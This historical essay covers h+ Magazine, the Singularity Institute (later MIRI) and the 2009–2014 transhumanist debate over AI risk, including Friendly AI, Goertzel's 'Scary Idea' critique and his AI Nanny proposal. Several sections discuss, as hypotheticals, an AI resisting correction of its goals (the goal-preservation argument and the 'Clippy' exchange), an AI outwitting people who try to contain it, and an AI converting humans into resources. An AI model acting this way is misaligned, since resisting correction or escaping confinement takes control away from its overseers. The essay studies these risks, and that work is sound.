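# h+ Magazine and the transhumanist dispute with the Singularity Institute over AI risk, 2009–2014

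## The magazine, the Institute and the people they shared

h+ Magazine was the main popular magazine of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Humanity+, a non-profit formerly called the World Transhumanist Association, launched it in October 2008. Over the next few years the magazine became one of the places where transhumanists argued about artificial intelligence. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation from the same movement, maintained that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity unless its designers made its goals safe in advance. Two of the magazine's contributors, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Hugo de Garis, objected, for different reasons. Many of the people in the argument knew each other well. Some sat on the same board, and the Institute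 had helped to pay for Goertzel's own AI project.

Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human thinking rather than skill at one task. Goertzel did much to popularize the term, and he described its origin in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director. In the early 2000s he was editing a book of papers with the working title "Real AI". He decided that the title would annoy people and asked his friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel afterwards learned that a writer named Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in an article on future technologies. The first AGI workshop was held in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008.

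The word "singularity" had at least two meanings in these circles. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* popularised it, the singularity was a coming period in which technology would change so fast and so deeply that it would transform human life irreversibly. R.U. Sirius, the magazine's first editor, has used the word more narrowly. In *TESCREALism* (2023), a conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, he described it as the point at which AIs become smarter than people and prediction fails, an idea he credited to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Kurzweil's meaning includes medicine and energy as well as computers, while the Institute was concerned with AI.

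### A hopeful magazine

The first issue came out as a free PDF, which the widely read blog Boing Boing (2008) announced on 16 October. Sirius, whose real name is Ken Goffman, had co-founded *Mondo 2000*, a glossy magazine of 1990s computer counterculture. The publisher, James Clement, told the news site KurzweilAI that he wanted to reach students and young professionals and hoped to be in print by the second or third issue (*h+ transhumanist magazine launched*, 2008).

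In his opening editorial in H+ Magazine (2008), Sirius wrote that when strangers asked what he did, he said he was working on a transhumanist webzine. Nobody knew what he meant, including people who worked at Google and Microsoft, though they occasionally recognized the Singularity when he mentioned it. He wanted the magazine to treat longer lives, better brains and advanced AI as one subject, because they were arriving together and would affect each other. According to an addendum, the magazine would also include "dissenting views, darker visions". The issue included Goertzel's article on iCub, a humanoid robot whose European designers had made its plans public. Goertzel was "guardedly optimistic" that open-source methods could do for robots what they had done for web browsers.

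In *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill That Sets Up a Firewall*, the science-fiction site io9 asked Sirius why he dwelt on how good the future would be when other futurists were writing about its dangers. He replied that Humanity+ had hired him to emphasise transhumanism, and that if someone had hired him to edit a magazine about coming crises, he would be explaining his pessimism instead. Sirius was a bit sceptical of the singularity, and he thought the movement had grown more careful, with transhumanists now running a foundation to monitor threats to human survival.

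*Ray Kurzweil* (Sirius and Orca, 2009), a long interview from the end of that year, shows the magazine at its most optimistic. It covered the brain, the climate and happiness, among other topics. Kurzweil thought the brain was a smaller engineering problem than it looked. He said the human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, or about 50 million without the repetition. About half of that describes the brain, which he equated to roughly a million lines of code. He was just as confident about energy, saying that solar power was doubling every two years and needed only eight more doublings to meet all human demand. That would have happened around 2025, but it did not. When Sirius asked how this differed from utopianism, however, Kurzweil named AI as the hardest danger of all. He said the risks of biotechnology had technical remedies, but there was "no purely technical solution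 to a so-called unfriendly AI", because everything depended on the machine's goals. This worry, from the movement's best-known optimist, was close to the Institute's own.

By then Betterhumans LLC had taken over the magazine, starting with the second issue in March 2009. In its press release, which Nanowerk (2009) ran as *h+ explores the area where our daily lives and science fiction are merging*, the company claimed more than 400,000 downloads for the first issue. Sirius had earlier told io9 that the PDF had received 400,000 clicks, so probably far fewer people read it. The second issue was themed "Is The Future Cancelled" and included an introduction to the singularity with Vinge.

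Betterhumans published the magazine only briefly. The magazine stopped on 1 June 2010 and came back on 20 July with Humanity+ as publisher again and Sirius still in charge, according to KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010). It was now a website without separate issues. The relaunch opened with a piece on the BP oil spill by the executive director of Humanity+ and an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher.

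Who ran the magazine after Sirius is harder to establish. Anarchivism's *H+ (Magazine)*, a page on a wiki about underground and technical publications, lists Michael Anissimov, Rachel Haywire, Goertzel and Peter Rothman as later chief editors, without dates. The wiki is not very reliable on details. It dates the second issue to autumn 2009, although the publisher had released it that March as the spring issue. There is better evidence for Goertzel. Goertzel (2011) mentioned in *Transhumanisten Interview*, an interview with a Danish website, that he was co-editing the magazine, and the cybernetics researcher Cliff Joslyn called him its editor in *Cliff Joslyn on the Global Brain* (2012). His co-editor for part of that time was Thomas McCabe, whom the wiki omits and whose undated biography appears on the futurist site World Transformed. The wiki is the only source for Anissimov's editorship,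 though he certainly wrote for the magazine.

### The Institute and its Summits

Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Its research centred on what he called Friendly AI, meaning an AI designed so that its goals are good for humans and stay so as it rewrites itself. Most transhumanists would have known the Institute for its conference, the Singularity Summit, first held at Stanford University in 2006. Sirius and Orca name Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and Tyler Emerson, who then led the Institute, as the Summit's founders. According to a biography of Anissimov, also on World Transformed, he co-created the idea at the age of 21. The Summit ran every year until 2012. Goertzel spoke at several, and later praised the Institute for inviting people who disagreed with it.

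Michael Vassar succeeded Emerson and was president from 2009 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He moved the 2009 Summit to New York and made it bigger. In January 2010 he stood for the board of Humanity+. His candidate statement, reproduced in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010), called the Summit "the largest H+ conference to date" and presented the Institute's new fellowship programme as a way of bringing graduate students into the H+ community full time. He had every reason to say this to transhumanist voters, but the Institute's president could still plausibly present its achievements as the movement's own, and he won a seat.

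Three years later the Institute was withdrawing from this role. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had helped to found. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that the community was now large enough for the Institute to turn to research and spend a much larger share of its money on it in 2013. The sale also required the Institute to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its announcement (MIRI, 2013), it explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that "MIRI" suited an organisation doing more technical work. Its mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

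### Shared posts and shared money

Goertzel told his Danish interviewer that he stood for the board of Humanity+ mainly to build bridges between transhumanists and AI researchers. He became chair when other board members suggested it, and Vassar then served on the board under him. Goertzel also held a position at the Institute, which came about because of money.

The money was for OpenCog, an open-source project to build software for AGI. Goertzel's company Novamente supplied the original code. *The Open Cognition Project*, the project's wiki page from early 2009, describes a design centred on a shared store of knowledge held in the computer's memory. Reasoning and learning programs plugged into a server that scheduled them to run, so different methods could work on the same knowledge. A separate document described how to assemble these parts into a full AGI. The project's stated long-term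 aim was to speed up the development of beneficial AGI, including tools and protocols for AGI safety.

In January 2008 the Institute began paying two people to work on OpenCog, a full-time software engineer named Gustavo Gama and a part-time AI developer named Joel Pitt. According to the wiki page, the Institute was the founding sponsor and a major source of funding. Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) reports that the company funded eleven students that summer to work on OpenCog and a sister project in biology. Interest from that year's Singularity Summit raised attendance at the developers' October meeting in California to thirty.

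Goertzel gave his account of what happened next in a 2010 blog post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. While the Singularity Institute was funding OpenCog, he had the title of Director of Research, but he directed only OpenCog, and other people ran the rest of the research. Support shrank after Vassar took over from Emerson. The Institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel eventually gave up the title. He wrote without bitterness and said the Institute had been good to him. He may have had the title slightly before the funding began. Nason, who interviewed scientists for his own science-news site, lists Goertzel as the Institute's Director of Research in an interview dated October 2007, though he could have added the description later.

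By Goertzel's account, the job amounted to one project, which was his own, so his title doesn't prove that he once shared the Institute's view of AI risk and then abandoned it. The episode shows that in 2008 the Institute was willing to fund someone else's attempt to build AGI. Two years later, people under its influence were writing to Goertzel that they hoped the same project would fail.

Several less prominent people also belonged to both sides. Pitt ran for the Humanity+ board in the same election as Vassar, and mentioned in his statement that the Institute had funded him. McCabe, the magazine's co-editor, was executive director of Humanity+ and looked after the Singularity Summit's website. Anissimov was the Institute's media director and helped to organise the Summit from 2009 to 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov*, a Less Wrong entry he wrote with Grognor and PeerInfinity. He also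 interviewed Yudkowsky, the Institute's leading researcher, for *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism*, the piece that opened the relaunched magazine. With the Institute's own media director asking the questions, the interview presented Yudkowsky's case clearly but hardly tested it.

The open disagreement of 2010 did not end these ties. Goertzel was still an adviser to the Institute in June 2011, when the science-news site Phys.org published *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011). In October 2013 he was vice chairman of Humanity+ and an adviser to MIRI, and Muehlhauser asked him how to found a research field.

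### Goertzel's email dialogues

Much of what the magazine published on AI risk after 2010 came from a single series. Late that year, Goertzel decided to turn his ongoing conversations with researchers into articles. According to his introduction to the collected edition, *Between Ape and Artilect* (Goertzel, 2014), he emailed each person a list of questions, replied to the answers, and after several rounds edited the exchange into one continuous conversation. He did most of them in late 2010 and early 2011, and the last in 2012. The book contains 26 conversations, more than half of which deal with AGI in some way. "Artilect" is de Garis's word for an artificial intellect vastly more capable than any human.

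The collection includes both sides of the dispute. Anissimov discusses the risks of superintelligence, and Muehlhauser and Goertzel debate rationality and the future of AGI. De Garis appears three times, once interviewing Goertzel. Goertzel warned readers that most of the pieces were dialogues more than interviews, because he included so many of his own opinions. The Institute's staff could answer him at length and in writing, but he chose the opening questions and edited the final text.

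The book is a fairly dependable record of what the magazine's readers saw. Goertzel rewrote some of the introductions and updated people's job titles to January 2013, but apart from formatting he left the conversations as they had appeared online. His list of publications, *Books*, gives the publisher as Humanity+ Press. He made his best-known criticism of the Institute in a separate blog post, written for his own site at about the time the series began.

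## The Institute's case as the magazine's readers met it

By then the magazine's readers had heard from Yudkowsky, whose interview opened the relaunched site in July 2010. Its title paired "Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism" with "How to Prevent the Universe From Being Turned Into Paper Clips". "Simplified humanism" was his own description of transhumanism. In an earlier essay he had argued that people would drag a child off a railway line, or cure a 45-year-old of a wasting disease, because they think life and health are good, and that transhumanists apply the same principle to a 95-year-old dying of old age. He thought transhumanist ethics were simpler than the ordinary kind because they made no exception for the old.

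Yudkowsky wanted much of what the magazine's other contributors wanted, but he disagreed with the more hopeful of them about whether it would come by default. He thought that once machines became much smarter than people, the future would depend on the machines' goals, and that very few possible goals would leave room for what transhumanists hoped for.

### Friendly AI and decision theory

Anissimov asked Yudkowsky eight questions, including what he meant by Friendly AI, why he worked on decision theory, and how an AI that could modify itself would keep its original desires. Kevin (2010) listed all eight on Less Wrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded the year before, in a post with the same title as the interview, *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism*.

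The Institute's interest in Friendly AI dated back to at least 2001, when it published Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. The book carried an endorsement from Goertzel, then chief technology officer of a company called Webmind, who called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". The Institute wanted an AI that would have no wish to get round its designers. When interviewers in 2009 described Friendly AI as a way to constrain an AI with rules, like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, Vassar flatly rejected the description. If an AI wants one thing and its rules require another, its designers have to outwit a mind that may be cleverer than theirs, and they have to succeed every time.

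Anissimov observed that most AI researchers seemed more interested in machine learning, expert systems and neural nets, and asked why Yudkowsky had chosen decision theory instead. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Textbook versions treat the agent as fixed, but an AI that can rewrite its own program also has to choose what kind of agent to become, and it may replace the rule it uses to choose. Edge's short biography, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, describes the theory he sought as a foundation for agents "that retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code".

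Yudkowsky, like Goertzel, hoped to create AGI, but he wanted to have the theory first. *John Baez interviews Eliezer*, a Less Wrong thread about his conversation with the mathematician John Baez, quotes his plan to complete the theory and then build an AI from it. If nothing went wrong after that, he wrote, "we Win". The thread also quotes a comment from October 2009 in which he said that anyone who had the complete decision process could run it as an AI, and that if he had it, he would already be coding it.

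Most of the theory did not yet exist. Notes from February 2011 on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy list decision theory and "friendliness theory" among the Institute's main lines of work and mention visiting fellows who were trying to model friendliness. That September, the Institute, since renamed MIRI, covered the subjects it thought relevant in a question-and-answer piece with its new research fellow Muehlhauser (MIRI, 2011). These ranged from game theory to metaethics and the psychology of concepts, and one of the questions asked for open problems.

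### Why an AI would keep its goals

Many people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible, because a sufficiently powerful AI could edit its own code and remove whatever its designers had put there. He replied that being able to change one's goals is different from having a reason to. He wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently preferred that people not die.

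Suppose an AI has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and always picks the action it expects to score highest. It now considers replacing this function, U, with another one, V. It predicts that if it makes the change, its later self will pursue outcomes that score well on V, and that if it doesn't, its later self will go on pursuing outcomes that score well on U. It can only use U to compare these two futures, because it has not yet adopted V. The future in which it keeps pursuing U will nearly always score higher on U, so it leaves its goals alone.

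A Less Wrong user who posted as "Clippy", an AI that wants only paperclips, acted this out in the comments on the interview. Another user offered Clippy a paperclip in exchange for its emotions. Clippy took this as an offer to make it care less about paperclips and refused, because one extra paperclip now would not make up for all the paperclips its altered self would later fail to make.

If this reasoning is right, it is reassuring only when an AI has good goals. Otherwise it is very bad news, because an AI whose designers made a mistake would have the same reason to resist having it corrected.

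In the magazine, Yudkowsky called this an informal argument that most decision systems with coherent utility functions would preserve those functions if they could, and added, "If I could prove it formally I would know a great deal more". Wei Dai, a regular participant on Less Wrong, was puzzled and asked what exactly Yudkowsky wanted to prove. Dai did not see why the general claim about most decision systems was interesting, and he thought it was not even desirable for a particular AI to always keep its goals. He argued that a Friendly AI ought, by its present goals, to turn itself into a paperclip maximizer if a powerful being offered it an enormous gain, as measured by those goals, in return.

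Another commenter, JoshuaZ, thought Yudkowsky had in mind a theorem that, except in certain pathological cases, a formally defined decision system will not try to change its goals. JoshuaZ thought this was very optimistic because nobody yet had a satisfactory definition of a decision system.

Dai's example barely weakens the informal argument, which was about most cases and already implies that an AI will change its goals when its present goals favour the change. A bigger problem is that an AI may want to keep its goals and fail. An AI that rewrites itself has to know that the new version has the old goals. In a 2008 post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI would need techniques whose guarantee would hold through a billion modifications in a row. He wanted proofs because even tiny risks add up over that many modifications. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance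 of corrupting the goals, the chance that something had gone wrong after a billion of them would be about 63 per cent.

He had been more confident about this in 2004, when he wrote that keeping a well-specified goal stable through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was finding a goal that would not wipe out humanity.

### Paperclips and the fragility of value

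The paperclips in the interview's title come from the Institute's standard example, a very capable AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The AI has nothing against people, but they are made of matter that could become paperclips, they use energy and land, and they might try to switch it off. The Institute worried that this kind of indifference could be fatal without any malice or rebellion. On Less Wrong, Yudkowsky told Clippy that a real paperclip maximizer would be content with a universe that had plenty of paperclips and nobody in it, and that one should picture "a ghostless device that maximizes paperclips".

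Nobody would deliberately build such a thing. The example is meant to show that something very intelligent can still lack good sense, which some of the Institute's critics disputed. Yudkowsky gave other examples to illustrate mistakes that people might really make. If programmers reward an AI by pressing a button when they are pleased, it may fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. If they train it to make people smile, it may produce smiles without any people. A later Institute publication considered an AI whose goal was to make humans happy. The easiest way to do this might be to rewire everyone's brain so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars.

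Yudkowsky argued for the fragility of value, the claim that a future shaped by goals that miss even part of what humans value would be worth little to us. A longer list of goals than these could therefore still fail. He imagined a mind that had almost every human value but lacked our dislike of repetition. It might find the best experience and replay it forever. He did not mind if the future was strange or its inhabitants were not human, but he thought most possible goals would produce a future without novelty, variety or anyone to enjoy them. He concluded that even people with no special attachment to humanity should not let AIs pick their own values.

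This is a strong claim, and the example of boredom shows only that some omissions would be disastrous. The danger also depends on how much power the AI has. An AI with slightly wrong goals can do limited harm if it has to share the world with people and other AIs, and they can correct it.

The Institute expected no such balance, because it thought a hard takeoff likely. In a hard takeoff, an AI improves itself from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence too fast for people to intervene. The mathematician I. J. Good had raised the possibility in 1965. An AI intelligent enough to design AIs well can design a better designer, which can do the same again, and nothing obvious makes this process stop near the human level. Combined with the argument about goals, a hard takeoff would leave people very little room for error. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described an AI's values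 as freezing forever once it is smart enough to guarantee its own improvements, so everybody would have to live with the goals it had at that moment.

### Asking the AI to work out what we want

The same post rejected the approach many people would try first, giving an AI a list of things its programmers think are good, such as socialism, libertarianism or making people happy. Yudkowsky's alternative, from 2004, was Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and act where those wishes agreed. This leaves room for moral progress, which a fixed list would prevent. It also gives people less reason to fight over who writes the program, since the programmers' opinions would carry no special weight.

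Nobody knew how to compute such a thing. In the discussion of the magazine interview, Nisan pointed out that the AI could not begin to behave well until it had done part of the computation. Its builders would need to write an approximation by hand, which could go wrong in many ways.

In the same discussion a commenter called red75 suggested also working on containment, or ways to confine an AI while people studied it. Nisan doubted that any human design could hold an AI able to outwit the people confining it. Red75 then withdrew the suggestion for a different reason. Let *p* be the chance that a team holds off building AGI until Friendly AI exists, and *s* the chance that a team which goes ahead can stop its AI in time. Each team is then safe with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*, and disaster is avoided only if every team is safe. With ten teams, each 90 per cent safe, the chance of avoiding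 disaster is about 35 per cent. Red75 thought that published advice on containment would raise *s* a little but also lower *p*, by making overconfident teams more willing to go ahead, and could easily increase the danger overall.

### Anissimov and the AI Nanny

Nine months later the magazine published Goertzel's dialogue with Anissimov, "Mitigating the Risks of Artificial Superintelligence" (20 April 2011), which Goertzel later included in his book. Anissimov worked for the Institute and also raised funds for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, according to Socrates's interview with him, *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (2010).

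Anissimov thought people badly underestimated what superintelligence would mean because they treated human intelligence as a peak. He said that humans were among the stupidest species that could have launched a civilization. One reasonable argument for this is that if intelligence rose gradually over evolutionary time, and civilization began soon after some species was clever enough for it, that species would be close to the minimum. One reader objected that Anissimov was generalizing from a single case. Another answered that several earlier human species had failed to produce a civilization, but the first replied that Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours.

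To show that an AI's goals matter, Anissimov asked whether people would rather have an AI based on Hitler or on Gandhi. The example is vivid but fits the Institute's case poorly, because Hitler had human motives, and an AI with inhuman motives could be worse without being wicked.

Goertzel suggested an AI Nanny, a mildly superhuman AI that would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technology for a time. He told Anissimov he was sure he could design one that worked properly, but Anissimov doubted it. Goertzel argued that building a Nanny would require less understanding than building a Friendly AI whose goals had to stay stable while it rewrote itself.

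Later that year, Goertzel (2011) explained the idea at length in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, another article for the magazine. He imagined a system perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. Its programmed goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. By then, he hoped, people would understand how to bring about a good singularity.

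He did not like the idea much, and compared it to government, which he also found offensive but necessary. He argued that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that ever smaller groups would be able to do ever greater damage, and that people would be less and less able to keep watch. He agreed that a fully Friendly AI would be better still, but said nobody had any idea how to make one. The following year he presented the proposal to academics in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. In it he also considered a Nanny that would prevent the singularity forever.

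The Institute disputed that a Nanny would be much easier to build. *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the proposal, cites a paper by Muehlhauser and his Institute colleague Anna Salamon for the view that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had already heard a stronger claim, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI, and found it "wholly implausible". He had a point about self-modification, because an AI that hardly changes itself does not need a guarantee that holds through a billion changes.

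But that was the part Yudkowsky had called straightforward in 2004. The Nanny would still need goals that did not go wrong when a powerful machine carried them out, and Goertzel's list contains many terms that programmers would have to define, such as "involuntary death". To work out which actions a majority would oppose if it knew about them, the Nanny would have to predict the wishes of better-informed people, which is a modest version of Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Goertzel admitted that specifying the goals was a hard problem with no perfect solution. He wanted the Nanny to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its goals, but conceded that it might misread that instruction too.

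He sided with Yudkowsky on one point. Asked why the Nanny would not drop its goals and make itself a dictator, he replied that greed and the corruption of power belong to human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals would have no automatic tendency to change them. A mistake in those goals is therefore as serious in a Nanny as in any other AI. He answered only "Oops" to one of the complaints he collected, that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny had started work, when it was too late to undo.

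## Two objections from the magazine's contributors: Goertzel and de Garis

Goertzel's best-known criticism of the Institute, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), came before the Nanny. He published it as a blog post on 29 October 2010, and IEET reposted it. Shortly before, he had written about his AGI work and received many hostile comments from people influenced by the Institute. One commenter, who Goertzel thought probably had no direct connection with the Institute, compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. Other people then emailed Goertzel to ask what he thought of the Institute's position, and he answered them in the post.

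Goertzel gave the name "the Scary Idea" to the claim that building AGI without a design shown in advance to be safe will very probably end humanity. He accepted that AGI is dangerous but disputed that extinction was very probable without such a design. He agreed with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that in the worst case AGI could wipe out humanity, though he thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could do so too.

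### The four premises

Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself. It has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
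3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the four premises. He found the one about random minds reasonably plausible but disagreed much more with the other three.

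Nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random, so the argument relies heavily on the fragility of value, which is supposed to explain why programmers who aim at human values will still miss. Goertzel doubted that value was fragile. Human values have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms, and he expected them to go on changing along with AGI. In a long Less Wrong thread about the post, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), one commenter replied that these changes took generations, while an AGI might remake the world in weeks. He wrote that a mountain can survive the weather but not a fall into the sun. Another thought Goertzel had misdescribed the worry, which was less about values drifting than about how hard it is to get even roughly human values into a program. I think the second commenter was right, and Goertzel came close to agreeing later in his post, when he called human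 values fuzzy and ever-shifting and said people grasp them largely through experience and empathy, without being able to state them.

Goertzel said a hard takeoff was possible, but that he could not estimate the odds with any confidence. He thought it very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. A commenter replied that nuclear fission had taken years of research, but the reaction itself was over almost at once, and understanding it protected no one in Hiroshima. The example shows that gradual research can end in a sudden event. But Goertzel was counting on a period when everyone could see that AGI had arrived and could decide what to do next, which would help only if the people building AGI were willing to stop.

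He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to turn out well if the AGI was apparently but not provably friendly. He thought the odds depended on features of the system that researchers would identify over the coming decades by experimenting with early AGIs.

Some readers on Less Wrong thought Goertzel had summarized the Institute's argument accurately and were surprised that he had needed to reconstruct it. Others shared his complaint. One participant suggested a 44-page chapter by Yudkowsky, but another looked through it and found little like the argument Goertzel wanted. A commenter who said he donated to the Institute asked where the formulas and probability estimates were. Most of these people had no evident position at the Institute. Someone addressed as Michael, probably Michael Vassar or Michael Anissimov, asked another commenter to write up his remarks, ideally as Institute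 literature.

The Institute later conceded part of the complaint. In 2012 Muehlhauser read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique by Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012) quotes Muehlhauser's reply that the objections were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

Goertzel also argued that most well-informed futurists rejected the Scary Idea, naming Bostrom, Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson. Commenters questioned whether Bostrom belonged among them, since he had urged caution about AGI in an earlier paper. Goertzel (2015) later wrote that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called advanced AI a potentially major existential risk and argued for heavy regulation. This position is much closer to the Institute's than the 2010 post suggests, although calling a risk potentially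 major is a weaker claim than calling disaster very probable.

### Empathy and trade

Goertzel had doubts about random minds because he thought intelligence and empathy might be connected. He suggested that a mind with enough real-world intelligence might tend to develop a sense of connectedness with the universe that would discourage it from crushing other sentient beings. He was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

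On Less Wrong, this suggestion produced one of the longest arguments in the thread. One commenter wrote that possible minds include every combination of intelligence and empathy. This is close to what is now called orthogonality, the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. A second commenter disagreed, arguing that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because a mind without it misses too many opportunities to cooperate. When someone offered human psychopaths as a counterexample, the second commenter replied that psychopaths are not intelligent enough, and do not live long enough, for the losses to catch up with them, a defense that would exclude any human counterexample.

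When asked how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium, he said he had none because he had nothing to gain by cooperating with one. His opponents thought an AI might lack empathy for people for the same reason.

Someone then brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a producer who is better at everything can gain by trading. In an invented example, an AI can make 1,000 bolts or 100 chairs in an hour, and a person can make one bolt or one chair. The AI gives up ten bolts for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person five bolts for each chair, both of them gain.

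A commenter called Nesov pointed out that this argument compares trading with people only to ignoring them, when the AI may also be able to turn people and the resources they use into something else. If the matter and energy that support one person could run a machine making 50 chairs an hour, the AI would do better to build the machine. Another commenter added that a superintelligence might use more resources explaining a job to slow-thinking humans and waiting for the result than doing the job itself.

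The defender of empathy replied that cooperation takes very little effort and can bring benefits forever, and that an AI which destroyed humanity might one day be held to account for it by something more powerful. Asked what people would have to offer, he compared them to dogs, which benefit their owners without understanding how, but this doesn't specify what the benefit would be. The trade argument works well for an AI that still depends on people to run factories and power stations, but it gets weaker as the AI learns to replace them. Even at its strongest, it would show only that an AI had a use for people, not that it had empathy for them.

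### Why he doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe

The Institute wanted a proof of safety before anyone built AGI, and Goertzel doubted that such a proof was feasible. He argued that mathematical proofs are about idealized computers, and that applying them to real machines depends on current physics, which scientists may revise. He also argued that even if someone proved that a design would always pursue some goal G, nobody knew how to define "safety" or "friendliness" precisely enough to serve as G. He dismissed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as good science fiction and wholly infeasible, and admitted that his own alternatives came with no guarantee either.

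He also thought the mathematics might be out of reach for any practical machine, and he strongly suspected that a highly intelligent system with limited computing power would have to be unpredictable to some degree. He had sketched a design called GOLEM, which he considered a possible path to a provably safe AGI that would not stray far from its original goal, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He added that GOLEM was still closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public.

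The point about physics seems weak to me. Engineers assume current physics whenever they calculate whether a bridge will stand, and a proof with assumptions can still rule out many mistakes. The worry about specifying G is much more serious, and Yudkowsky shared it. But these doubts all concern the Institute's remedy. AGI is no less dangerous if nobody can prove it safe, as several people on Less Wrong said. One of them described a continuous range between hoping for the best and waiting for a complete proof. He did not think a complete proof was feasible, but wanted researchers to move towards one.

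### Building early AGIs to learn from them

Goertzel's own plan was to build some early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video-game characters and robot maids. Researchers would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and use the results to develop a theory of both. Humanity, knowing far more than it did in 2010, could then decide whether to build something capable of a hard takeoff, pause because of the risks, or build an AGI Nanny.

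His greatest worry about this plan was that "nasty" people would use the early systems for destruction, or rush to build a superhuman AGI that then did harm of its own accord. One Less Wrong commenter asked how this differed from the Scary Idea. Another answered with an analogy to nuclear weapons. Governments can try to control who has bombs if the danger is misuse, but if the first nuclear reaction might set fire to the atmosphere, it doesn't matter who starts it, and the only protection is not to start one.

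An experiment will not reassure someone who fears the second kind of danger. Some commenters compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs when first run. Programmers find the bugs by running the software, but running a self-improving AGI might itself set off a takeoff. Other commenters found this absurd and asked why people clever enough to build the machine could not build somewhere safe to test it.

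A third proposal in the Less Wrong thread combined the two approaches. Researchers would build AIs somewhat cleverer than themselves but would not let them carry out their own improvements. The AIs would look for a provably Friendly design, and people would check the proof before anyone built the new system. The proposal's author thought this safer than banning AGI until a proof existed, because a project already using AI could stay a year or so ahead of reckless competitors. The plan depended on keeping the AIs confined, which the Institute's supporters doubted anyone could do.

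### The cost of waiting

Goertzel also objected that the Scary Idea would do harm if more people believed it. Many people die each day, and he was sure that advanced AGI would help to cure disease and greatly extend life. He half-jokingly reversed the Holocaust accusation, saying that anyone who avoided creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries was killing his grandmother. He suspected that humans could not manage the other technologies they were developing without help, and that AGI was their best hope of surviving the century.

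Goertzel gave no such figures, but some invented ones illustrate how much depends on this. For an AGI that nobody has proved safe, a believer in the Scary Idea might put the chance of a hard takeoff at 80 per cent, the chance that the AGI's goals then leave out something important at 90 per cent, and the chance that this ends humanity at 95 per cent. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 68 per cent. A doubter who answers 20, 50 and 80 per cent gets 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the difference between them comes from their estimates of a hard takeoff.

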